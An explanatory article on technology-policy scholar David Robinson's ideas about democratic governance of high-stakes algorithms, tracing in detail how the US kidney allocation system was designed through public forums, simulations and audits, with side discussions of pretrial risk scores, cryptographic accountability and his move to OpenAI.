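# David Robinson on Democratic Governance of Algorithms, from Kidney Allocation to OpenAI

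## Who is David Robinson, and what does he mean by governing an algorithm?

David G. Robinson is a scholar of technology policy who studies how people can govern software that helps make important decisions about their lives. He co-founded Upturn, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works with civil rights groups on technology. In his book *Voices in the Code* (2022), he describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials made the Kidney Allocation System (KAS). These US rules, in force from 4 December 2014, rank patients for each donated kidney. Robinson joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2023 and led transparency work on its safety team. He resigned in autumn 2026 with an essay arguing that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

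Robinson trained in law, as he told his publisher in the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, though some press reports call him an engineer. The computer scientist at Upturn was his co-founder, Harlan Yu. Robinson also holds degrees in philosophy from Princeton and in philosophy, politics and economics from Oxford, according to The Org's career listing, *David Robinson*. His interest in technology began with the rules about using it. He has mild cerebral palsy, and as a child he wrote illegibly until his school let him bring a word processor to class. Word processors had existed for years by then, he told Princeton Alumni Weekly, but getting permission to use one changed his life.

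After Oxford he went back to Princeton to help the computer scientist Ed Felten set up its Center for Information Technology Policy. He then took a law degree at Yale, and he and Yu started Upturn in a living room. They wanted to supply engineering knowledge to people who campaigned on criminal justice or health care, who knew their issue but not the software that had begun to shape it. Robinson also taught law at Georgetown. He was a visiting scientist at Cornell from 2018 to 2021, working on the book, and later became a visiting scholar at Berkeley and a faculty member at Apple University, which trains Apple employees. According to The Org, he moved to OpenAI in May 2023.

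### Moral choices inside technical ones

Robinson uses the word "algorithm" as newspapers do, to mean rules that run in software, though strictly it covers any set of rules for solving a problem, including long division by hand. He is interested in high-stakes algorithms, which help decide something important in a person's life, such as a transplant, a job or release from jail. Whether an algorithm is high-stakes doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. The code that arranges the pixels of a video is intricate, but it doesn't require a public meeting.

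Robinson worked on these problems in the courts for years. After an arrest, a judge has to decide whether to release the defendant or hold them in jail until trial, and in many places the judge now gets a software estimate of how risky release would be. If the software estimates a 10 per cent chance that a defendant will be arrested again before trial, a statistician can check whether that figure is accurate. Whether 10 per cent is enough to jail someone whom the law presumes innocent is a moral question, and if the judge's screen labels the defendant "high risk", somebody has already answered it. The answer matters a great deal to the defendant because, as Robinson points out in the Russell Sage Foundation interview, people in jail struggle to gather evidence for their defence, and prosecutors often offer them release in return for a guilty plea.

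Such choices tend to escape debate because they look like part of the engineering. A lawyer or parent who might object takes the number for a technical finding. The programmers may know it isn't one, but often nobody has told them what to choose. In a system that assigns pupils to schools, someone has to choose between giving each applicant the best available seat and putting together a mixed class, and the finished program will do one or the other even if no official considered the choice. In *Voices in the Code*, Robinson describes experts who end up "holding the moral microphone". Officials do little to check them. At a seminar that Stanford's AI institute, HAI, wrote up in *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), he said that policymakers lack both the expertise and the confidence to ask the key questions.

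Some of these choices are very small. As Robinson was finishing the book, he got a call from data scientists at the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that ran the national transplant network under federal contract while KAS was made. They asked how many decimal places to use in patients' allocation scores. If two patients' scores differ only in the fourteenth decimal place, the difference has no medical meaning, and giving the kidney to the patient with the higher score is effectively a random choice presented as a measurement. The callers thought that if the data could not separate two patients, the system should openly choose between them at random.

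Robinson calls numbers a "moral anesthetic". Like anesthetics, they can be abused, but he doesn't think they are always an evasion. When many patients need the same kidney, a score at least allows someone to act.

Robinson says that ordinary elections fail in practice to settle the moral questions that algorithms raise. In principle, voters elect officials, officials buy software, and voters who dislike the results can elect someone else. He calls this a fine intuition to start with, but judges and lawyers have used risk scores without understanding the choices built into them, and New York City for years assigned high-school places using algorithms it had not made public. Voters can hardly punish officials for decisions they don't know about. These examples are good evidence that ordinary oversight has missed things, but they are weaker support for giving each algorithm its own democratic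 process, since better-informed officials might be enough. Robinson was also less sure whether the same ideas apply to a company or a private university. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly that it depends, and that people were only starting to work through the question.

### What disclosure cannot do

In *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), Robinson, Yu, Felten and four others argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Publication is the usual remedy for secret rules, and legal scholars had been recommending it for automated decisions for twenty years. Robinson and his coauthors accept that full or partial transparency helps in many cases, but they reject the belief that it is enough on its own.

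Disclosure has several problems. Most people cannot read code, and even experts are poor at predicting what it will do. In machine learning, a program derives its decision rule from data, so the published code may show only how the program learned and not the resulting rule. Publication can also expose private records or teach tax cheats which signs auditors look for. And a person who has read the published rule still cannot tell whether anyone applied it in their case.

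A visa lottery illustrates this last difficulty. A program might give every applicant a random number and admit those with the lowest numbers. Even if the agency publishes the code, the list of applicants and the results, an outsider cannot check the draw. Running the program again produces different numbers, so the outsider cannot tell an honest draw from one that an official repeated until a friend won.

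*Accountable Algorithms* offers a way around this that requires less disclosure. Before the draw, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters computed from its rule. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the agency cannot later produce a different rule that fits it. After the draw, the agency can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the result came from the committed rule without revealing the rule. The random numbers have to come from a source that no interested party controls.

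Kroll and colleagues want decisions to have a property they call procedural regularity. It requires that the same rule produced every decision, that the authority fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, that anyone with the rule and the inputs could reproduce each decision, and that nobody with a stake in the outcome could influence the random part. Designers have to build this in from the start, because no general method can determine, for every finished program, whether it has a given property, so testing afterwards will always leave gaps. They also warn against relying on the maker's word, citing a radiation machine approved on its manufacturer's claims, in which a subtle bug led to six accidents and three deaths.

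"Accountable Algorithms," the 2017 paper, acknowledges that procedural regularity does not make a rule a good one. A child-welfare office could use software that applies one rule consistently when choosing which reports of neglect to investigate, and still treat poor families more harshly. The records behind such software come from past investigations and from contact with public services. Robinson notes that wealthier families use those services less, so the same conduct at home is less likely to lead to an investigation. The cryptography would still verify that each decision followed the rule. Someone has to choose that rule, and the paper says much less about who that should be.

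### Upturn and the bail reformers

Robinson encountered that gap in the courts through his work at Upturn. Within about five years, legislators in all fifty states had changed their pretrial systems, often hoping to jail fewer poor and minority defendants, and many places had made risk assessment central to the changes. Critics were already saying that the tools might reproduce racial disparities and that defendants could not see how they worked. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson raise problems that would remain even if both complaints were resolved.

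One problem is what they call "zombie predictions". A risk tool learns from the records of defendants who went through the system before the reforms. If a court has since begun sending reminders of court dates, fewer people will miss them, but the tool will keep predicting the old rate. It will therefore tend to overstate defendants' risk and undermine the reforms it was introduced alongside.

Courts use a decision-making framework, in effect a table, to turn a risk score into a recommendation to release, supervise or detain. Koepke and Robinson point out that the moral judgement about how much risk justifies jail is built into this table and gets little public scrutiny. They also fear that statistics will gradually make the vague notion of "dangerousness" seem scientific, and so make it easier to lock people up for what they might do.

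Zombie predictions are a technical fault that newer records would do much to fix, but no quantity of records can settle where a court should draw the lines in its table. The argument about those lines shows that a person could inspect every line of the software and miss the most important decision, because that decision is in an accompanying policy document. It doesn't show that judges decide better without a score, since a judge working alone also draws a line somewhere and need not tell anyone where it is.

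### Four tools

By the time he wrote the book, Robinson had sorted the proposals for governing such systems into four groups: participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. He says this is only one way to arrange them. The ideas were popular, but hardly anyone had tried them, in large part because of what each tool requires of the people who would have to use it. The research institute Data & Society, describing a talk he gave there, wrote that most ideas for public involvement were "still on the drawing board", and Robinson called a chapter of the book "Democracy on the drawing board".

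Participation means that people affected by an algorithm help decide how it should work. Robinson supports it for the ordinary democratic reason that people who must live under a rule should have a voice in setting it, with some exceptions such as children. But asking people to take part also demands their time, and those with the most at stake often have the least to spare. In a panel discussion that Hendrix published as *Voices in the Code* (2023), Robinson said that participatory budgeting in Brazil, in which residents help decide how to spend public money, has worked better where organisers paid for childcare and food. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist on the same panel, raised the more basic obstacle that someone rejected by a landlord or hiring manager may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

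For Robinson, transparency means letting people see what a system does in a form they can understand. He told the panel that earlier in his career he had argued that if governments published more of the data behind their policies, participation would follow. He came to think that publication achieves little until somebody writes plain-language summaries and draws graphs. That fits with *Accountable Algorithms*, which had found raw code a poor basis for trust. But he admits that relying on explanation brings a new risk, because the experts who do the explaining gain power over what everyone else understands. Good explanation is also expensive, and an organisation that would rather avoid an argument has no reason to pay for it.

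Forecasting means simulating what a proposed algorithm would do, and to whom, before anyone adopts it. Policymakers call this an impact statement. A formula means little to most people, but while it can still be changed, a chart can show them that their own age group would get half as many kidneys. For this to work, someone has to hold the data centrally and publish the results, so that each affected group doesn't have to repeat the analysis. Whoever does this also needs a reason to be honest about the drawbacks, because the sponsors of a new system usually have reasons to play them down.

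Auditing is measuring what an algorithm does once it is in use, and publishing the results. It can catch harms that the forecast missed. Robinson wants the auditor to be separate from the operator, as in finance, because the two have different incentives. In the transplant system, an independent body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, analyses the outcomes of a process that another organisation runs. Many fields have long used independent auditors, but high-stakes software was rarely open to any scrutiny when the book came out. Kroll and colleagues also found that outside testing often cannot verify much about software whose designers did not plan for it.

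Robinson learned about the transplant system from two students in "Governing Automated Decisions", a law seminar he ran at Georgetown. The class studied one failure after another, but this example seemed to have gone fairly well. The people who allocated kidneys had been using versions of all four tools for years, without thinking of it as AI ethics. Robinson wanted the students to write it up, but both were about to start work as lawyers. A couple of years later he left Washington for Cornell to write it up himself.

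## How was the US kidney allocation algorithm made, and what did public input change?

The kidney allocation rules that Robinson went to Cornell to study came out of a long series of attempts to ration treatment for kidney failure. Dialysis, which cleans the blood by machine, became a lasting treatment only around 1960, when Belding Scribner, a doctor in Washington State, introduced a Teflon shunt that let staff connect the same patient repeatedly. Scribner had four machines and far more patients than they could serve. He had a committee of lay people choose among the patients whom doctors had found medically eligible, and the members seem to have preferred men with incomes and families. The public disliked the arrangement. Robinson disliked it too, in his talk at Data & Society, but he thought it was honest to treat the choice as an ethical one that did not belong to doctors alone.

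Transplants raised the same problem in the early 1980s, when cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, made it practical to use a stranger's kidney. In 1984 Congress called for a national computer system to match organs with patients. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for that system, and its bylaws reserve at least a quarter of its board's seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families.

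Early versions of the algorithm favoured patients whose tissue type closely matched the donor's. Tissue types vary with ancestry, so kidneys tended to go to patients of the donor's race. Black Americans develop kidney failure at about three times the rate of white Americans, but most donors were white, so the rule put Black patients at a disadvantage. As anti-rejection drugs improved, OPTN gave tissue matching less weight, and waiting time gradually became the main factor.

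### Faults in the queue

Ranking patients by waiting time ignores how long a kidney is likely to work and how long a patient is likely to live. According to OPTN's 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, many kidneys that could have worked for decades went to patients with few years to live. Younger patients often got kidneys that wore out early, and then rejoined the list.

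The rule for counting waiting time was also unfair. Adults began to earn waiting time only after joining the list, which required a referral to a transplant centre. A patient with a good specialist could join before starting dialysis, while someone who spent five years on dialysis before anyone mentioned a transplant got no credit for those years.

Patients whose immune systems reject most donors fared worst. Pregnancy, a blood transfusion or an earlier transplant can leave a person "sensitised", with antibodies against other people's tissue. The usual measure is CPRA, which OPTN (2021) defines as the percentage of deceased donors expected to have at least one antigen that the patient cannot accept. In 2010 an unsensitised patient received about 17 compatible offers a year, compared with 0.09, or one every eleven years, for a patient with a CPRA of 100 per cent.

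The old rules gave four extra points, each worth a year of waiting, to everyone with a CPRA of 80 per cent or more. This was too much for patients just above that threshold, who got transplants at more than twice the rate of unsensitised patients. It was far too little for patients at 100 per cent, who made up about 5 per cent of the list and received less than 1 per cent of the transplants.

### LYFT and the Dallas forum

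OPTN's board ordered a full review in 2003, and a year later it told the reviewers to consider ranking patients by how much longer a transplant would let them live. The resulting measure was life years from transplant, or LYFT. If a patient would probably live fifteen years with a particular kidney and five on dialysis, the LYFT score for that kidney would be about ten. The argument for LYFT was that the same number of donated kidneys would produce more years of life.

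In February 2007 OPTN held a public forum on LYFT at an airport hotel in Dallas. Hundreds of people came, including surgeons, nurses, social workers, transplant recipients and living donors. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles, was the first speaker without a medical degree or a PhD. Grawe had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, and had looked after himself well enough to delay needing a transplant. He argued that LYFT would penalize him for that, because he would reach the list older and with fewer years to gain. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

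Grawe disputed whether years gained should decide who gets a kidney, so his objection would stand even if LYFT estimated everyone's survival perfectly.

Many people had reason to share his complaint. The independent Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients ran a simulation comparing LYFT with the old rules. It found that under LYFT, the share of transplants going to people in their twenties would triple, while the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half.

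Robinson told his Data & Society audience that OPTN abandoned the pure LYFT approach after the Dallas meeting. According to OPTN's own timeline, however, the kidney committee was still asking for comments on LYFT in September 2008 and discussed it again at a second forum, in St Louis, in January 2009. Robinson attributes the decision to Grawe's appeal and the clarity of the age simulation, while OPTN's 2012 proposal reports complaints about complexity. Many transplant centres keep medical tests up to date only for patients near the top of the list, but a patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so centres could not tell whom to prepare.

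These accounts are compatible, but they make it hard to credit the change to one patient's speech. Grawe stated the moral objection clearly, the simulation showed the scale of the problem, and hospitals had their own practical objection.

### Age matching and the law

The St Louis forum included patient groups such as the American Association of Kidney Patients and the National Kidney Foundation, as well as surgeons' and physicians' societies. Participants wanted something simpler and recommended that the committee consider matching kidneys to patients by age. In February 2011 the committee published a concept later called the 20/80 plan. The fifth of kidneys likely to last longest would go first to the fifth of patients likely to live longest. For the remaining kidneys, patients within fifteen years of the donor's age would have priority.

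The plan addressed the objection to LYFT fairly directly. Robinson explained that each age group would keep roughly the same chance of a transplant, and only the kind of kidney its members received would change. For example, a 55-year-old would usually get a kidney from a donor of similar age.

In August 2011 the committee received feedback that age matching conflicted with the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. According to Stanford HAI, this objection came from the government. The committee consulted lawyers and dropped age matching. Public input had helped produce the proposal, but the law ruled it out or at least made it too risky to pursue.

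The committee also tried sorting patients and kidneys into five bands each and matching each band of patients to the corresponding band of kidneys, but simulations showed large differences in waiting time between bands. It reviewed more than fifty simulation runs in all.

Its compromise, released for public comment in September 2012, kept the part of the plan that covered 20 per cent of kidneys and returned the other 80 per cent to a system based mainly on waiting time. Some professional groups still objected. They feared that fewer people would donate a kidney to a young adult relative who could expect a good one from a deceased donor, and they pointed to a fall in living donation after an earlier rule gave children priority. Dialysis Patient Citizens' *OPTN/UNOS Approves New Deceased Donor Kidney Allocation Policy* praised the decision to count waiting time from the start of dialysis, which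 would help people who had not been told about transplants. The board approved the new system in 2013.

OPTN forecast that the compromise would yield 8,380 more years of life annually. It calculated this by multiplying the median survival after a transplant by the number of transplants: 12.73 years for 11,365 recipients under the new rules, against 11.82 years for 11,531 recipients under the old. The total therefore includes years that patients would have lived on dialysis anyway. The simulation also estimated the median extra years compared with staying on the list, which rose from 5.01 to 5.27. The same multiplication with those numbers gives a gain of about 2,100 years, which is still a real benefit from the same supply of kidneys but about a quarter of the forecast.

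### How KAS ranks patients

The system first grades each available kidney using the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI). The index replaced a division into "standard" and "expanded criteria" kidneys, which doctors had come to read as good and bad even though some expanded criteria kidneys worked better than some standard ones. The 2014 version combined ten facts about the donor: age, height, weight, ethnicity, high blood pressure, diabetes, cause of death, creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), hepatitis C, and whether the donor was declared dead after the heart stopped. Statisticians had weighted these facts using the records of nearly 70,000 transplants. The score is a percentile, so a kidney with a KDPI of 90 per cent has a higher estimated risk of failure than 90 per cent of the previous year's donor kidneys, and lower scores are better.

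For adult patients, the equivalent is the estimated post-transplant survival score, or EPTS. It uses only age, diabetes, previous transplants and years on dialysis. The terms of the published formula can be grouped like this, where "previous transplant", "not yet on dialysis" and "diabetes" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

EPTS = 0.047 × (years of age over 25) + 0.398 × (previous transplant) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.130 × (not yet on dialysis) + diabetes × [1.262 − 0.015 × (years of age over 25) − 0.237 × (previous transplant) − 0.099 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) − 0.348 × (not yet on dialysis)]

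A lower score means a longer expected life, and the system also converts this score to a percentile. Because of the legal objection, the system does not use age as an explicit dividing line, but age still matters a great deal in the medical score. For a patient without diabetes, a previous transplant counts about as much as eight and a half extra years of age.

EPTS is a modest predictor. Given two recipients, it ranks them in the right order about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss and about 87 per cent for the score used for liver patients. Adding every other available factor would raise its accuracy only to about 71 per cent. OPTN therefore used EPTS just to separate the top 20 per cent from everyone else. This avoids fine distinctions across most of the list, but patients immediately above and below the cutoff may have nearly identical prospects and very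 different access to the best kidneys.

The kidney's KDPI determines the order in which groups of patients receive offers. Patients with a CPRA of 98 per cent or more come first in every case. The proposal then set out the following order, in outline:

| KDPI of the kidney | Who comes next |
|---|---|
| 20% or less | Exact tissue matches in the top 20% by EPTS, past living donors, local children, local adults in the top 20%, then others |
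| 21% to 34% | Exact tissue matches, past living donors, local children, local adults, then patients further away |
| 35% to 85% | Exact tissue matches, past living donors, local patients of any age, then patients further away |
| Over 85% | Exact tissue matches, local and regional adults together, then the rest of the country |

Points determine the order of patients within each group. A patient earns one point for each year of waiting, now counted from the start of dialysis even if the patient joined the list later. Three regional organ procurement organisations, in California, Iowa and Michigan, had already tested this rule in a voluntary pilot. Patients who join the list before dialysis earn waiting time once their kidney function is low enough. Patients also get up to two points for partial tissue matching, and past living donors get four.

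Points for sensitisation rise on a sliding scale that OPTN derived from the rate of compatible offers. A CPRA between 20 and 29 per cent earns 0.08 points, one between 80 and 84 earns 2.46, and one of 98 earns 24.40. A CPRA of 100 per cent earns 202.10 points, as many as two centuries of waiting would. Even that would do little for a patient with no compatible local donor, so patients at 99 per cent also got priority across their region and those at 100 per cent across the country.

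Suppose a kidney with a KDPI of 50 per cent becomes available, and the leading candidates are Ana and Ben, two local patients of the right blood type. Neither gets points for tissue matching. Ana is 32, has no diabetes and started dialysis three years ago, when she also joined the list. After two pregnancies, her CPRA is 82 per cent. Ben is 60, has diabetes and is not sensitised. He started dialysis six years ago, but nobody referred him for a transplant until two years ago.

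Ana has 5.46 points, 3 for waiting and 2.46 for sensitisation. Ben has 6 points for waiting, so he gets the first offer. If his waiting time had been counted from when he joined the list, he would have had 2 points and ranked well below Ana. Under the old rules, Ana would also have received the full four points for sensitisation, putting her ahead by about 7 to 2.

If the kidney's KDPI were 15 per cent, EPTS would matter as well. Ana's raw EPTS score is 0.77 and Ben's is 2.80. If hers is in the top 20 per cent nationally and his is not, she would be in an earlier group and get the offer, even though Ben still has more points.

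### What happened after 2014

*New national allocation policy for deceased donor kidneys in the United States* (2014) describes the adopted rules, which kept the main features of the compromise. The forecast had shown higher transplant rates for Black, Hispanic and highly sensitised patients. Robinson reported that after 2014 the racial gap in listed patients' monthly chance of a transplant "greatly narrowed". He credited the new clock, which gave a large boost to people who had joined the list late because of poor access to care.

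That explanation is plausible because the clock directly addressed the disadvantage, but several rules changed on the same day, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. The comparison also leaves out patients who were never listed. Robinson noted that this group includes many people without good access to care, even when a transplant would help them.

In thousands of pages of records and a series of interviews about the redesign, Robinson found hardly any discussion of geography, a large source of unequal access. The country was divided into donation service areas, and a kidney usually went first to patients in the area where the donor died. The registry found that a patient's service area affected their chances of getting a kidney more than any other factor that was not supposed to matter. Median waits were more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others.

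In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung, sued over rules under which a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone farther from the donor. Within days, her lawsuit led the network to replace the lung boundaries with circles around donor hospitals. The kidney boundaries changed later. Under OPTN's *Eliminate the Use of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation Policy*, a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital replaced the old areas, with extra points for patients closer to the hospital. The change took effect on 15 March 2021, according to HRSA's *Policies*, a log kept by the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network.

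UNOS reported that transplants increased for every age group and every level of sensitisation in the first three and a half months. This was encouraging, but donations from deceased people were growing anyway, and more kidneys can raise every group's total without making the shares fairer. Location also still matters. According to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026), one large study found a sixteen-fold difference between transplant centres in how quickly patients got a kidney, partly because surgeons differ in which kidneys they will accept.

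### Race in the formulas

Patients can start earning waiting time before dialysis if their estimated kidney function falls low enough. For years many laboratories used an equation that raised the estimate for Black patients, so a Black patient could qualify later than a white patient with the same blood test result. KAS counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, but this did not restore the time lost before it. OPTN required race-neutral estimates from July 2022, and from January 2023 it required transplant programmes to restore waiting time to Black patients whom the old equation had delayed.

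Rohan Khazanchi of Boston Children's Hospital and colleagues later examined 181,314 records and linked the restored waiting time to higher transplant rates among Black patients, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* put the gain at 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, though newer figures showed rates declining again. Restoring time corrects a past wrong for people already on the list but can't help those who have trouble getting onto it.

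Race had also been part of KDPI. The 2012 formula estimated that a Black donor's kidney had about a 20 per cent higher risk of failure than an otherwise identical kidney from a donor of another race. That made the kidney look worse to surgeons deciding whether to accept it. OPTN removed race and hepatitis C from the calculation in October 2024. The American Kidney Fund, in *Finalized change to OPTN calculation for deceased donor kidneys is a win*, welcomed the decision as a way to make more organs available.

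### The paused replacement

OPTN had meanwhile been planning to replace KAS with "continuous distribution". Each patient would get one score combining factors such as waiting time, sensitisation and distance, instead of being sorted into groups before points were counted. This would remove many of the sharp boundaries in KAS. The kidney committee considered extending longevity matching beyond the top 20 per cent, a possibility the 2012 proposal had raised for the future. It decided against this, partly because EPTS and KDPI might not be accurate enough across their whole range, and partly because patients in the middle might lose access.

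The designers of such a system choose how much each factor should count, and there are far more possible combinations of weights than a committee can simulate one by one. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, write that the tools for this work had advanced little since computer simulation was introduced in 1995.

HRSA paused all new work on continuous distribution from 1 July 2025. It wanted OPTN to deal first with "allocation out of sequence", in which the organisations that recover organs skip patients on the ranked list, often to place a kidney before it deteriorates. HRSA reasoned that a new ranking should wait until the network could ensure fairness in the existing one. At the kidney committee's meeting that month, a member objected that both jobs could be done at the same time and that continuous distribution would ease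 many of the same problems, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). The committee turned to smaller projects, including updating the EPTS and KDPI formulas.

The pause was to last until OPTN had fixed the problem, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). By January 2026 a working group had drafted three proposals, including a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys. In April the group's chair told the board that progress also depended on technology and resources (OPTN, 2026). HRSA (2026) announced no restart in its August update.

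## What does Robinson conclude from the kidney case, and does it apply elsewhere?

Robinson admires the process that led to KAS and thinks courts, employers and welfare offices could learn from it, but he found limits to each of the four tools. He never presented KAS as a finished success. In his Russell Sage Foundation interview, he described democracy at its best as "a hot mess" that produces a compromise people can live with until they come back and improve it.

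### Participation

Robinson bases his case for participation on how much the kidney proposal changed. The experts wanted to maximise years of life, patients and others objected, and the final rules were very different. But during congressional oversight of UNOS, an email became public in which its chief executive compared public participation to putting a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall. Robinson found this troubling, but he told a panel at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2022 that it didn't describe what had happened in the kidney case, and that many of the experts were still angry.

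The comparison is weaker evidence that patients were the ones who stopped the experts, since transplant centres had objected too.

Robinson found that people's opinions changed as they argued. He had at first thought of public opinion as a raw material for officials to collect. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the process was like tumbling rocks together until the hard edges wear away. After LYFT failed, people mostly stopped arguing about whether to maximise total benefit and looked for ways to increase it without sharply reducing any group's access. They came to agree on what was possible and what would at least be fairer than the old rules, while still disagreeing about what would be best.

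Robinson concluded that the participants had come to see the process as legitimate. In his Data & Society talk, he described the outcome as "earned, mutual acquiescence" rather than consensus, and said that people were "worn down" until they accepted a compromise they had helped to make. But people stop objecting when they are exhausted as well as when they are persuaded. According to Stanford HAI, Robinson had interviewed ten experts by April 2020, including the surgeon who chaired the committee, but people who gave up early would have been harder to find.

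He also admits that participation doesn't always bring power. A decade of meetings didn't change the geographic boundaries, but Miriam Holman's lawsuit over lungs then led to their removal. Robinson thinks the result was right but doesn't recommend the procedure. Holman's lawyers came from a leading litigation firm and worked for free, and the judge had to act quickly on what was in effect a 300-page crash course written by one side. He said committees try hard to reach agreement partly because the losing side can go to a court or a legislature.

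### Transparency, forecasting and auditing

The transplant network discloses about as much as anyone could ask for, including the exact formulas. But Robinson found it hard to tell from five single-spaced pages of rules where the kidneys go. He had read thousands of pages of records before talking with participants helped him begin to understand them. Even with this much transparency, outsiders depend on whoever explains the system to them.

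One example is the network's "access to transplant score", which UNOS created to compare how much patients' chances depend on things that are not supposed to matter, such as race or where they live. Robinson told the panel that deciding what belongs on that list is a loaded choice, but that people can't have an informed debate without such an analysis. As a safeguard, he would also publish the underlying data so that critics can redo the work. Academics did challenge the kidney modellers on some points.

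Robinson gives forecasting his clearest endorsement, because a simple chart showed people in Dallas what LYFT would do to each age group. But a forecast covers only what somebody thinks to ask about. Robinson believes the kidney debate focused on the balance between total benefit and equal chances partly because changing a few numbers in the algorithm would alter it. Other ways to help patients, such as developing artificial kidneys or paying for anti-rejection drugs for longer, got less attention. He compares this to a case in Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. Los Angeles adopted an algorithm to decide which homeless people should get shelter first, but Eubanks argued that the city needed more beds.

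Robinson thinks auditing also worked well, because the independent registry's annual reports gave everyone the same facts to argue from. However, the transplant system also shows how measurement can do harm. Federal authorities can shut down a transplant centre with poor results, so centres have a reason to turn away patients who might do badly, including those who have no one at home to look after them. Robinson heard one surgeon tell a meeting, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." Patients who are turned away may never appear on the waiting list, so checks of the list's fairness can miss them.

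### Where technical work ends

When the UNOS data scientists asked Robinson how many decimal places an allocation score should have, he first thought it was a question for experts, but he changed his mind as they talked. Under KAS, a year of waiting earns one point, so a difference of one in the fourteenth decimal place equals about a third of a millionth of a second of waiting. Statisticians can work out how precise a score is. Robinson concludes that once the data no longer separate two patients, the technical work is over and someone has to make a moral choice about how to treat people with equal claims.

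The boundary is harder to find in less extreme cases. Someone has to decide how large a gap between two scores must be before it counts as a real medical difference, and that decision needs both statistics and a view about fairness. In this case, data scientists also had to notice the problem and ask an outsider about it. Robinson calls this habit moral humility and told the panel he would want it alongside the right material incentives.

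In a Slate article quoted in *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022), Robinson traces the habit to Scribner's dialysis committee in Seattle. The doctors taught its lay members some kidney medicine but did not tell them how to choose. Later reporting suggested that the committee had favoured white applicants and male breadwinners, so giving laypeople the choice did not make it fair.

Robinson raised a similar difficulty on the panel. Surveys have found that the public wants to put former alcoholics lower on the waiting list for livers, even when they would do better with a transplant than other patients. Some campaigners support participation because they expect it to produce the outcome they already favour, such as ending pretrial detention. Robinson asked whether they were committed to the process or to the outcome, but he did not settle the question.

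In written comments to the panel, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that much of machine learning's appeal comes from the attempt to take politics out of policymaking. Deborah Raji added that officials find it easier to point to an algorithm than to take responsibility for a decision. J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology and society at Cornell, warned that compassion without a system can also produce severe inequalities. When people in the US raise money online for medical care, donors respond directly to individual stories. Matias cited research on COVID campaigns, which found that more than 40 per cent raised nothing and the top 1 per cent received a quarter of the money.

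### Who took part and who set the terms

Robinson largely concedes that the participants were not typical patients. Clive Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting because he was active in a group for people with his disease. Another activist got involved because his kidney doctor was on the policy committee. Robinson called the outreach "very haphazard" and said he would not hold it up as a model.

Robinson told his Data & Society audience that inviting "impacted communities" isn't enough, because someone still has to decide who they are. He would start with a few people who know the system, ask each of them who else has a stake, and continue from there. Raji cited Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss, who warn against treating participation as a design fix, and said it is easy to let one patient represent all patients. Grawe's argument about age could be good even if he wasn't a typical patient, but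 a group of well-connected patients may never hear the arguments that other patients would have made.

This matters most for people who never reach the waiting list. They have little reason to attend a meeting about how to rank it, and many won't know about the meeting. Robinson accepts this criticism, and the kidney case offers no good answer. Dialysis clinics would be one place to look for these patients, since, as he pointed out, people spend about twelve hours a week there.

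Participants may also find that experts have already chosen the options. San Francisco's school system asked families to rank schools and used an algorithm to assign places. According to *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), such rankings give a coarse and incomplete picture of what families need, and a process that looks democratic can still lead to autocratic decisions. The paper recommends letting people influence the system's design as well as state preferences about its results. Participants in the kidney case had some of that influence, since they helped defeat one design and suggest another.

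Matias thought experts could still steer such a debate by defining its terms. Robinson had shown the panel a picture of a scale with "equity" on one side and "utility" on the other, and Matias asked who had decided what those words meant. Robinson replied that whoever does the central analysis should act almost like a trustee for everyone else. That answer is reasonable where an independent body does the analysis, as in transplantation, but much less reassuring if the analyst works for the company selling the software.

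Raji suggested relying less on participation at the design stage. She said researchers who study hiring software have shifted towards giving outsiders access to audit it and question its use. She also wants people to be able to challenge decisions about themselves. Patients know how a formula's decisions affect their lives, even if they may not know which variables belong in it. Robinson's four tools allow for such audits and challenges, though his kidney story is mainly about people who spoke up before the rules took effect.

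### The British liver algorithm

A British case shows that an algorithm can go wrong even when its makers consult patients and run simulations. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, describe a national system introduced in 2018. For each available liver, it estimates how long every patient would survive with that liver and how long they would survive without a transplant, then offers the liver to the patient with the largest difference. This is essentially the idea behind LYFT. The British algorithm put younger patients at a disadvantage because it counted survival only over the next five years.

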